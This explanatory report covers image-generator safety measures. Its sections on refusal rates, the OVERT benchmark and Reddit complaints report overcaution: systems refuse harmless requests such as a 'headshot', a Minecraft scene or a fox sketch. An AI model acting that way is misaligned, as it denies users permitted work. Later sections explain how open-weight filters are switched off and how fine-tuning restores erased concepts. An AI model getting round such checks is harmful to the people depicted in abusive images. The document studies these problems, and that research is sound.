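The images a CSAM classifier misses depend partly on how its maker built it. Tech Policy Press explains that some makers train their models on real abuse images, while others rely on indirect signals, such as the person's estimated age. A classifier that relies on indirect signals may miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Companies that buy these tools usually can't find out which method the maker used, so they may not know which images need a second check.

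### What stricter checks cost

Stricter checks usually block more harmless requests. OpenAI measured this in March 2025, when it launched the image generator in GPT-4o. It tested the prompt and output checks alone, then with the chat model also able to refuse a request before the image tool ran. It used three sets of prompts: conversations from outside testers trying to defeat the safeguards, synthetic conversations written to test each rule, and prompts meant to reflect ordinary use.

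| Prompts | Safe results, checks alone | Safe results, with chat refusals | Allowed requests not refused, checks alone | Allowed requests not refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals cut the rate of unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. Much of that increase came from violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where correct compliance fell from 91.7% to 79.5%. For erotic content, it fell from 91.2% to 88.4%. OpenAI's rules allow a lot of fictional violence and very little erotic imagery, so a cautious chat model has more chances to wrongly refuse violent images.

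On the ordinary prompts, the extra refusals made little difference to either kind of mistake. Over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 0.7%, so most people would rarely have noticed the additional layer, and unsafe results fell only from 7.1% to 6.8%. Oddly, the ordinary prompts led to more violations than the hostile ones, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The company describes the ordinary prompts as representative of real use, but it drew them from across its safety categories, so 7% is probably far above the rate for all requests.

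OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 show how often the system lets harmful content through, but not how often it blocks harmless prompts. The September card shows that the system blocked slightly fewer hostile prompts than before, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't simply made the filters stricter.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether image generators refuse harmless prompts and accept harmful ones. The researchers used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that contain alarming words but ask for something harmless, such as a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the video game Minecraft. People checked a sample from each of the nine categories and agreed that more than 92% of the prompts the language model had labelled harmless were harmless. The researchers also made harmful counterparts and gave smaller sets of both kinds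 to five systems.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |

These systems are now old. Even for 2025, the figures don't measure how often people met wrongful refusals, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept prompts that another model tended to refuse and ran FLUX at its strictest setting. The test is more useful for comparing systems.

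In general, the safer systems also refused more harmless prompts. Across systems and categories, the rank correlation between safety and refusals of harmless prompts was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. DALL·E 3 gave safer results in ChatGPT than through the developer interface, but in ChatGPT it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both places and set them more strictly for the general public.

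An image generator can refuse fewer harmless prompts without producing more harmful images. Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than FLUX or Imagen and also gave safe results more often on harmful ones. The researchers credit its text filter, which used a language model and could take more account of meaning.

Caution doesn't explain some of the refusals. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX also refused a larger share of the harmless prompts. In one pair, the refused prompt asked for a video-game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes, and the accepted prompt asked for a realistic version of the scene.

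Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts in safer language before sending them. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut ChatGPT's refusal rate from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Users would have received a picture more often, but many of the pictures would not have shown what they asked for.

Some products now tone down requests without telling the user. *A Safety Report* describes how Nano Banana Pro modifies risky prompts to produce safer images. A novelist who asks for a bloody battlefield and gets a tidy one is also poorly served, but a count of refusals would include the request among the successes. OpenAI's figure for harmless pictures in its September test would too, but the prompts in that test were hostile, so a tamer picture was the right result.

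### Whose pictures get blocked

An average over-refusal rate can hide that some people are refused far more often than others. Cheng and colleagues mention a case from February 2024, when Google's Gemini reportedly rejected requests for pictures of white people but accepted similar requests for other groups, and Google apologized.

Age can have a similar effect. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator, it didn't allow users to edit realistic photos of children, so it needed a classifier to tell children from adults. In OpenAI's test, the classifier recognized 97% of the 1,113 photos of children and missed about 33. It recognized only 77.6% of the 919 photos of adults and mislabeled about 206. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children and warned that the classifier might misclassify younger-looking adults. Some adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own portraits.

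That may be justified to protect children, but it burdens adults who happen to look young. OpenAI didn't break the results down by sex, race or disability, so we can't tell whether some groups of adults were more likely than others to lose access to the feature. The company did publish results by race for its 2026 CSAM classifier, and they showed a large gap in detection. There could be a similar gap in wrongful blocks that no one outside the company knows about.

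### What users complain about

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied how users experience refusals. They collected Reddit discussions up to October 2024 about six AI tools that make text or images, and analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. Discussions of all six tools included examples of filters stopping malicious requests, and users of three of the tools said they were glad of this.

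They also found that users of five of the six tools complained about harmless requests being blocked, and users of all six complained that the filters ignored context. One user could not ask for a "headshot", apparently because the word can also mean a shooting. Another asked for four pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one. When the user asked why, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know. Writers of horror and fantasy complained often, since their work contains a lot of violence, which is normal in published books of those genres.

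Annoyed users are more likely to post, so the study can't show how common these experiences were. One user described getting so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool. Refusal rates leave out this effect because they don't count requests that people are too afraid to make.

Wrongful blocks become more serious when the company also uses blocks to decide whose account to suspend. OpenAI measured an over-refusal rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts in 2025. At that rate, a designer who makes 100 pictures a week would get about 36 wrongful refusals a year. An abuser might get 36 refusals in one evening. A company that only counted blocks could suspend both, so it has to look at how quickly the blocks accumulate and what the person was asking for.

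Filters will still make mistakes, and users need a way to appeal. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 AI tools and found that only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court. Most of those appeals covered only account restrictions, so a user whose image was blocked could usually only rephrase the request.

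## What happens to the filter when a model's weights are published?

A filter attached to an open-weight model works only if the person running the model also chooses to run the filter. The two are separate programs, so someone who runs the model at home has the image as soon as the model generates it, even if the filter never runs.

Better recall does little when most people switch the filter off. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the violating pictures it checks, but checks only a tenth of those made at home because the other users have disabled it. It then stops 9.5% of the violating pictures made at home, and raising its recall to 99% would increase that to only 9.9%. The one-tenth figure is invented and probably too high, since people who want fake nudes have a reason to turn off a program that blacks out nudity.

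A filter released with the weights is still useful to people who want one, such as a parent with a family computer or a greeting-card business that runs the model on its own servers, where customers can't remove the filter.

### Licences and account bans

Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms like those in Stable Diffusion's licence "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Stability AI can't act on a breach it doesn't know about, and a model running on a home computer need not send the company any record of the prompts or pictures. The licence is easier to enforce against a business that sells a service under its own name, because Stability AI can see what the service does and knows whom to sue.

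Account bans depend on the user needing an account, and nobody counts the attempts on a home computer.

Publishing weights also makes mistakes hard to correct. If a hosted filter misses a certain kind of picture, the company can replace it for every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one, even after the maker has deleted its own copy.

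### From developer to victim

A person doesn't need technical skill to misuse an open-weight model, because others have already done the difficult work. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer, such as Stability AI or the Chinese company Alibaba, trains a model and publishes the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai distribute them. Other people download the model, adapt it by fine-tuning and upload their version, which someone else may adapt again. Builders of nudify tools then put one of these versions behind a simple website or app. A customer uploads a photo of the victim, and the resulting picture may spread on social media or a forum.

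Once a model's weights are published, the developer's filter remains in place only if everyone between the developer and the user keeps it. A company that sells fake nudes would block its own product by keeping the filter.

Few companies train capable models and few large sites host them, but many people use them. Kamachee and colleagues therefore think safeguards by developers and hosting sites could have the most effect. They looked for evidence in video generation, where open-weight models were spreading in 2025 much as image models had in 2022. They searched for the names of ten popular families of open video models in three Reddit forums for sexual AI content and three general ones. Two families accounted for about 86% of the results in the sexual forums, compared with 40% in the general ones.

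Search results are a rough measure because they don't show how many videos people made, and much sexual AI content depicts nobody real. The concentration could mean that the makers of those two families could have prevented a good deal of abuse by releasing them differently, or that the same users would have settled for the third-best model.

### Models of particular people

Some adapted models are made to depict one person, and Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) set out to count them in *Deepfakes on Demand*. Most of these models use a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes much less memory and computing power than retraining the whole model. A powerful home computer can do this in about 15 minutes with a small collection of photos. The creator can then share the additional weights, and anyone with the original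 model can use them to put the same face in new pictures.

The researchers collected every model that uploaders to Civitai had tagged "Celebrity" and, after an initial check, concluded that almost all of them were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Despite the tag, some of the people depicted were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

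For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate pictures with the models. They inferred each model's purpose from its tags and description, looking for words such as "porn" or "sexy". Civitai didn't allow sexual pictures of real people, so its example images would not have revealed that use, but many descriptions still suggested sexual purposes.

They also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux (a newer model family from Black Forest Labs) hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled each one by hand according to whether its name or description pointed to a real person. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they analysed in detail, 96% depicted women, and there was no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

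The 15 million downloads don't measure the number of victims or fake nudes. One person may download dozens of models and hardly use them, and some users may only want to see an actor in a medieval costume. But a model downloaded once can produce any number of pictures, and the count leaves out models that people share privately.

The hosts' written rules did not keep these models off their sites. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

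### The July 2026 test of Hugging Face

Hugging Face also lets people use models without downloading them, through small web applications called "Spaces" that the site's users build. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested whether the image-editing Spaces would undress a person in an image.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics identified the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest for image editing on 25 June. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, to avoid harming a real one, and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse this kind of request.

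Nine models are too few to give a rate for the whole site, but the researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. In a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cites their finding that 3% showed evidence of checking the finished pictures and none checked the prompts or uploaded photos. Some Spaces may have had checks that the researchers couldn't see, though the seven successes suggest that such checks were uncommon among the leading tools.

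To find out what people were asking for, AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests without producing pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that these Spaces received 1,081 requests within a week, though the researchers hadn't labelled the tool as suitable for adult content. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. About 650 requests did so, and 95% of those targeted women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, concerned a minor.

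These percentages don't describe everyone who uses image generators. Someone who wants to brighten a holiday photo can do it in ChatGPT, so a site with few checks probably attracts more than its share of requests that other services refuse. One person may also have sent many of the 1,081 requests.

Visitors to the Spaces don't control the program, unlike people who run a model on their home computers. The builder of a Space can therefore add a filter that visitors cannot remove, and Hugging Face can require one as a condition of hosting. Publishing the weights didn't prevent anyone from filtering these tools.

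Hugging Face's reply is known mainly from *Wired*, which Hassan quotes. The company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning pictures across the whole platform was not technically possible. This may be partly true, since each Space is its builder's own program and many have nothing to do with images. Hassan asked the company to explain the specific technical obstacles by 20 August and to say whether it had ever tried such filtering or scanning.

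On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces for the ability to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Its technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), explains that detecting nudity isn't enough, because people also make explicit pictures with consent, so the test must also check that the person in the result is recognizably the person in the uploaded photo. The prototype offers Hugging Face a way to find the tools that need a filter without scanning all of the platform's traffic. It doesn't disprove the company's claim, since testing a tool from time to time is a much smaller job than checking every request it receives.

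Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the test's findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content.

### What does an open release add?

People were making fake nudes before anyone could download an image generator, so the existence of abuse with open-weight models doesn't show how much of it the models caused. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing technology. An analyst would start with a specific threat, then establish how serious it was without open models and how well society already defended against it. The analyst would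 then look for evidence of additional harm, assess how hard that harm would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, had not established how much risk open models added.

Before general-purpose AI models, people made NCII with photo-editing software and the AI nudify tools that spread from 2017. Kamachee and colleagues describe these older methods as slow, difficult to use without skill, or unreliable at producing realistic images. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose models let people with no technical skill target any woman using one photo. A classmate who would never have learned to edit photos convincingly could now make a fake nude.

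The existing defences mostly dealt with sharing pictures rather than making them. When Hawkins and colleagues reviewed the law in early 2025, EU rules required online platforms to have a procedure for removing illegal content, Britain prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and no US federal law banned making them. Those rules did little about a picture that pupils passed from phone to phone or that a blackmailer sent only to the victim. Governments have since begun to target the tools that make the pictures, and by July 2026 the EU was about to ban nudify apps, according to Stan. A ban on apps may still miss general-purpose editing models like the ones AI Forensics tested.

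Evidence of additional harm is harder to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The total includes other forms of exploitation, such as AI-written guides to grooming children, and reports can increase because people become more aware of a problem. Even a perfect count wouldn't separate the effect of published weights from that of better AI in general.

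The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted are more direct evidence, because people made them by adapting published weights. Nobody could have done this with DALL·E 2, because OpenAI kept its weights private. Together with the drop in the skill and time needed, these models are strong evidence that the first open releases greatly increased the risk of NCII. The total increase is unknown, partly because another developer might soon have published a similar model if Stability AI had not.

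A model released in 2026 may add little harm, because anyone can already download models that make fake nudes. But each new developer can make the same argument, even as the tools keep getting better. Hawkins and colleagues found that the creation of deepfake models accelerated after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion. Flux may have attracted people who were dissatisfied with older models, or enthusiasts may have been remaking models of the same celebrities. Remakes would add less harm, though a more convincing fake can hurt its victim more.

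### The case for publishing weights

Kapoor and colleagues also describe how open models benefit society. Researchers can examine the models directly, as Rando and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's filter, instead of relying on a company's account. People can also adapt the models to purposes their makers never considered. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on photos of cows to get better pictures of livestock.

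Privacy is another reason to run a model at home. Someone restoring old family photos, or an artist working with a consenting nude sitter, can keep the pictures off a company's servers. On a hosted service, the checks that protect other people require the company, or at least its software, to examine everything the user uploads.

Open models also limit the power of a few companies to decide what images people can make. A political cartoonist with an open-weight model would not have had to wait for OpenAI to relax its early ban on pictures of public figures. The horror and fantasy writers in Gao and colleagues' study would gain a similar freedom. These benefits are substantial and go to far more people than the minority who want to make fake nudes.

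Kamachee and colleagues reply that developers can support openness without publishing every model. A developer can choose what to include in the training data, test a model for abuse before release, and keep it private if the results are bad. Stability AI tested the first Stable Diffusion with a group of early users, but Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that it had examined the model's ability to make NCII. They accept that no safeguard for an open-weight model is perfect, but argue that making abuse slower and more difficult still reduces it. Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about how much developers can achieve, because fine-tuning is so effective at adding a real person's likeness after release.

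Sites that host published models also choose what to allow. Hugging Face says it champions "responsible openness", and its rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. But when Transformer asked about models of teenage celebrities for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's head of communications invited people to report content that broke the rules, and did not answer whether the company was looking for such models itself. Transformer also quotes an article in which Hugging Face executives wrote that for deepfake pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Schools, parents and legislators can help reduce demand, but only Hugging Face can remove files from its servers.

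The case for removal is strongest when a model has little purpose except to sexualize a particular person, because researchers and artists lose almost nothing if a host refuses to carry it. General-purpose editing models are harder to judge, because a model that can change a jacket into a raincoat may also be able to undress the person wearing it. Deleting all such models would take useful tools away from many people. A host could instead require a filter on every Space that edits photos of people. This would protect the people pictured from casual visitors, but not from someone who downloads the model and runs it at home.

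## Can a model be trained so that it cannot make harmful images?

A developer can try to change the model itself instead of attaching a filter to it. Data filtering removes unwanted pictures from the training set before training. Concept erasure fine-tunes a finished model so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing. Both methods act on the weights, so someone who downloads the model has no separate program to switch off. But that person can still train the model further, and most of the research on these methods is about how much further training it takes to undo them.

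### Choosing what the model never sees

In data filtering, a classifier scores the training images for content such as sexual material, much as an output check scores finished images. The developer drops every image that scores above a threshold and trains on the rest. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes using a threshold of 0.2 on one public collection, which kept more than 90% of the images. The paper also notes that developers of image generators usually disclose little about their training data, so outsiders rarely know whether a company used a threshold or what it was.

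An early exception was OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022. OpenAI built classifiers for violent and sexual pictures, starting from a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each. People then labelled pictures the classifiers had flagged, to reduce false alarms. To find the kinds of pictures the classifiers missed, OpenAI searched its collection for pictures similar to violating examples they tended to misjudge, and had people label those too.

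OpenAI set its classifiers' thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on something new later, but that removing what a model has already learned is much harder. The classifiers removed about 5% of a collection of hundreds of millions of images, or at least ten million, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

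Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. When OpenAI prompted a model trained on the filtered collection with "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while a model trained on the full collection had drawn some women. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might have been biased as well.

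OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and data filtering removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so the developer counts each dog twice during training. Real pictures don't fall into such neat groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original collection or the reduced one, and gave each picture *x* the weight

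*w*(*x*) = P(original | *x*) / P(reduced | *x*).

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being "original", the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. But the weights can only amplify pictures the filter left in, so they can't help if it removed every picture of a certain kind.

OpenAI loosened its broad data filtering for sexual and violent pictures when it built DALL·E 3 in 2023, and added narrower classifiers for the worst kinds. This provided more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. An early version of the model could still make sexual images, which OpenAI addressed partly by checking prompts and outputs. A company can safely loosen its data filtering in this way only if it hosts the model.

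### How much does data filtering reduce harmful output?

Developers rarely train the same large model twice, so it is hard to separate the effect of data filtering from the effects of other changes. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *No Safe Dose*. They trained one model design on collections that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images, which ranged from none to 9.6%. They then generated 10,000 images with each trained model and used four classifiers to judge them.

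A model trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. The difference appeared only with prompts designed to provoke unsafe pictures. The effect depended on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number, so removing a given share helped as much in a collection of 8 million as in one of 1 million. Removing unsafe images did not reduce picture quality on three standard measures.

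Cleaning the training set helps, but the model trained on the clean set still produced an unsafe picture about one time in six. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. When they trained on real pictures instead of synthetic ones, the lowest rate was 23.1%. Some of these results may be false alarms by the classifiers, but a model can also combine elements of its training images into something that appeared in none of them.

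The main difficulty in preventing CSAM is that a model may be able to combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult sexual content, even if known abuse images were removed from its training set. Child-safety organizations therefore advise developers to keep pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children would work. Because a direct test would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless substitute and checked whether a model trained without pictures of children could still draw a child wearing glasses.

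The first problem was finding the children. The researchers compared more than 20 automated methods, and the best one detected 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that didn't. If 7% of a collection of 2 billion images show children, that method would leave

2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million

of them in the training set.

Removing the detected pictures made the stand-in harder to produce, and the children in the results looked several years older. But a dozen attempts or fewer still gave a 95% chance of producing one, and further training on pictures of children removed most of the remaining difficulty. Creţu and colleagues concluded that removing children from the data gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. They acknowledge that the number of attempts may be different for real abuse material, which is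 more complex than a pair of glasses.

They also tested what would happen if the detector were perfect, using a Pokémon that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses, a combination the model had not been trained on. Perfect data filtering can apparently stop someone who only writes prompts, but not someone who can retrain the model.

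The side effects resembled those OpenAI had found. On one of the two training sets, the model became worse at drawing playgrounds, because most pictures of playgrounds have children in them. The prompt "mother" produced older women, and one model's pictures of women looked more like paintings. An overall quality score barely reflected these changes, which is a reason for caution about Friedrich and colleagues' finding that data filtering does not reduce quality.

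More drastic data filtering can work better. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then couldn't get it to draw a person. This prevents fake nudes but also harmless images, such as a birthday card with a grandmother on it.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the users who left

Stability AI's releases of Stable Diffusion served as a large unplanned experiment. The company trained the first versions, known together as 1.x, on web pictures that included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used a classifier to remove adult content from the training data. It released a successor, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the adapted versions of each that users had shared on the hosting site Civitai.

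| Model | Sexual-content versions | Ratio of sexual to other versions | Other versions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between data filtering and less sexual use. The number of model versions for sexual content fell about 200-fold from Stable Diffusion 1.x to 2.x, then rose again with SDXL. They infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images, though SDXL's technical report gives no details.

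The ratio complicates this. It divides the number of sexual-content versions by the number of other versions, so 0.20 means one sexual version for every five others. The ratio fell only about 2.5-fold, because the other versions fell too:

199 (fall in sexual versions) ≈ 81 (fall in other versions) × 2.45 (fall in the ratio).

People made 930 non-sexual versions of 2.x and 186 sexual ones. If they had adapted it for sexual content in the same proportion as 1.x, there would have been about 456 sexual versions. So most of the drop from 37,075 to 186 happened because hardly anybody adapted 2.x for anything, and only the part from 456 to 186 reflects a change in what the remaining users made.

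Data filtering may have driven away many of the users who left version 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who complained that it was censored, and one who said people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content. But another user complained that it also handled celebrities and artists poorly. Version 2 had a different component for reading prompts, which could explain some of that weakness, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that design changes and community preferences may have contributed to users leaving.

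Whether this counts as success depends on which of the four claims about a filter is being tested. Stability AI's new product was associated with far less sexual content than its old one. But the old one was still available, and anyone who disliked 2.0 could keep using 1.x. For those users the result was displacement, and they didn't even have to find a new tool. Some newcomers may have tried 2.0, failed to make what they wanted and given up, but the counts don't measure how many did. They also don't measure how many people were harmed, because many sexual-content models draw cartoons or invented adults.

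A laboratory comparison also suggests that the alternative mattered. Researchers gave both generations the same 4,703 prompts, and a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Data filtering roughly halved the nudity on that test, while the number of sexual-content versions fell 200-fold. The two measures aren't equivalent, but people who can choose between a good tool and a mediocre one nearly all choose the good one, rather than splitting their time in proportion to quality.

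The order of release therefore matters. If Stability AI had filtered the training data for its first model, dissatisfied users would have had no unfiltered model to use instead, at least until another developer released one.

The episode also shows why a developer might hesitate to train a model this way. Stability AI lost the users who wanted pornography, and most of those who wanted other images, such as landscapes or robots, left too. Much of an open-weight model's appeal comes from improvements that users share, so a developer whose model drives away one large group of enthusiasts may lose the others.

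Developers that report filtering their training data don't all get the same result. Kamachee and colleagues describe a popular open-weight video model whose developer stated, in one sentence, that it had scored and filtered all its training data for sexual content. The model still became a leading tool for making sexual videos. The developer didn't publish its threshold or answer the researchers' questions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the filtering was weak or users later trained the model on the kind of content that had been removed.

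### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Data filtering requires the developer to know what to remove before training, and training takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 graphics-processor hours to train, or 17 years on a single processor. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs far less. It starts with a finished model and requires no new pictures, only the name of the thing to erase.

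A diffusion model makes a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise in an unfinished image and taking some of it away. Gandikota and colleagues' method, which they call Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, keeps an unchanged copy of the original model and uses that copy's predictions to set a training target for the new one:

target = *e*(*x*) − *η* [*e*(*x*, *c*) − *e*(*x*)]

- *x* is an unfinished, noisy picture.
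- *c* is the concept to erase, given in words, such as "nudity".
- *e*(*x*, *c*) is the noise that the original model predicts in *x* when it has the words *c* as its prompt.
- *e*(*x*) is the noise it predicts with no prompt.
- *η* (eta) is a positive number that sets how strongly to erase.

The part in square brackets is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the model's prediction. Normally, the program adds a multiple of this difference to make the picture match the prompt, but erasure subtracts a multiple of it. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original model predicts noise of 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 with the word "nudity", a difference of 0.20. With *η* = 1, the target is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and with *η* = 3 it is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10.

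The program then adjusts the new model's weights to bring its prediction for "nudity" closer to the target. It repeats this about 1,000 times with other noisy pictures. Afterwards, a prompt that mentions nudity steers the new model away from it.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a rule about probabilities:

P_new(*x*) ∝ P_old(*x*) / P_old(*c* | *x*)^*η*

The more likely a picture is to fit the concept, as estimated by the old model, the less often the new model should make it. For example, the old model might be equally likely to make two pictures, one with an 80% chance of fitting the description "nudity" and the other with a 10% chance. With *η* = 1, the new model should make the first 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 times less often than the second. With *η* = 3, it should make it 8³ = 512 times less often.

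The developer must also choose which weights to change. Some weights connect the picture to the words of the prompt. Changing only those works well for removing an artist's style, because the style disappears when a prompt names the artist and other styles stay mostly intact. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so to remove it the researchers changed the other weights, which affect the picture whatever the prompt says.

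On the same 4,703 prompts, the erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 134 pictures with nudity, compared with 796 for the original and 417 for version 2.0. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but did more damage to the model's other pictures. The researchers measured this damage by how often a classifier could recognize ordinary objects in the pictures.

| Strength *η* | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
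|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing a concept can also leave much of it in place or damage unrelated concepts. After "church" was erased, the model tended to leave out the crosses but keep the building, and a classifier still recognized a church in 54% of the pictures, down from 74%. Erasing "French horn" almost eliminated French horns, but it also cut the recognition of nine unrelated objects from 76% to 49%.

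*Obliviate* (2026) adapts the method to autoregressive generators, the type that OpenAI began using in ChatGPT in 2025. It involves the same compromise, since a larger *η* generally erases more but markedly reduced picture quality on one of the three models tested.

### Does the concept stay erased?

Gandikota and colleagues believed in 2023 that users couldn't get around erasure even if they had the weights, which would have made it safe to publish an erased model. Later tests contradicted this. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues found that erased concepts can return even when nobody is trying to bring them back. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the resulting models on other material, as a developer might do to improve a model. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities.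 In another they erased violence, hate, harassment and self-harm.

The table shows three of the methods. The celebrity columns give the share of pictures in which a recognition program identified the erased person, and the unsafe columns give the share that a classifier labeled inappropriate.

| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Unsafe, after erasure | Unsafe, after fine-tuning |
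|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

Ordinary fine-tuning almost completely restored the celebrities that ESD had erased. UCE, which calculates the new weights directly instead of training them, was much more stable. But it hadn't removed much unsafe content to begin with, as 65% of its pictures in that category were still inappropriate straight after erasure. MACE combines direct calculation with training, and did best on unsafe content.

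The likely reason is that many of these methods suppress a concept without destroying the information about it stored in the model. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that some of the concept must return whenever the new training pushes the weights in a direction that overlaps even slightly with the erased one. Pictures of different celebrities have a lot in common, so some overlap is hard to avoid. Occasionally an erased object appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. One model that had been trained to erase cars produced a car when prompted for an airplane.

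Data filtering has a milder version of this problem. Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output from a model trained on clean data by 8.7 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the difference between models trained on their cleanest and most contaminated datasets.

Some researchers now train models specifically to resist relearning. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two tasks. In one, the model practises on harmless pictures so that it keeps its general ability. In the other, the program makes the model worse at the unwanted concept by minimizing

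*L* = *L*_max + *β* *L*_noise.

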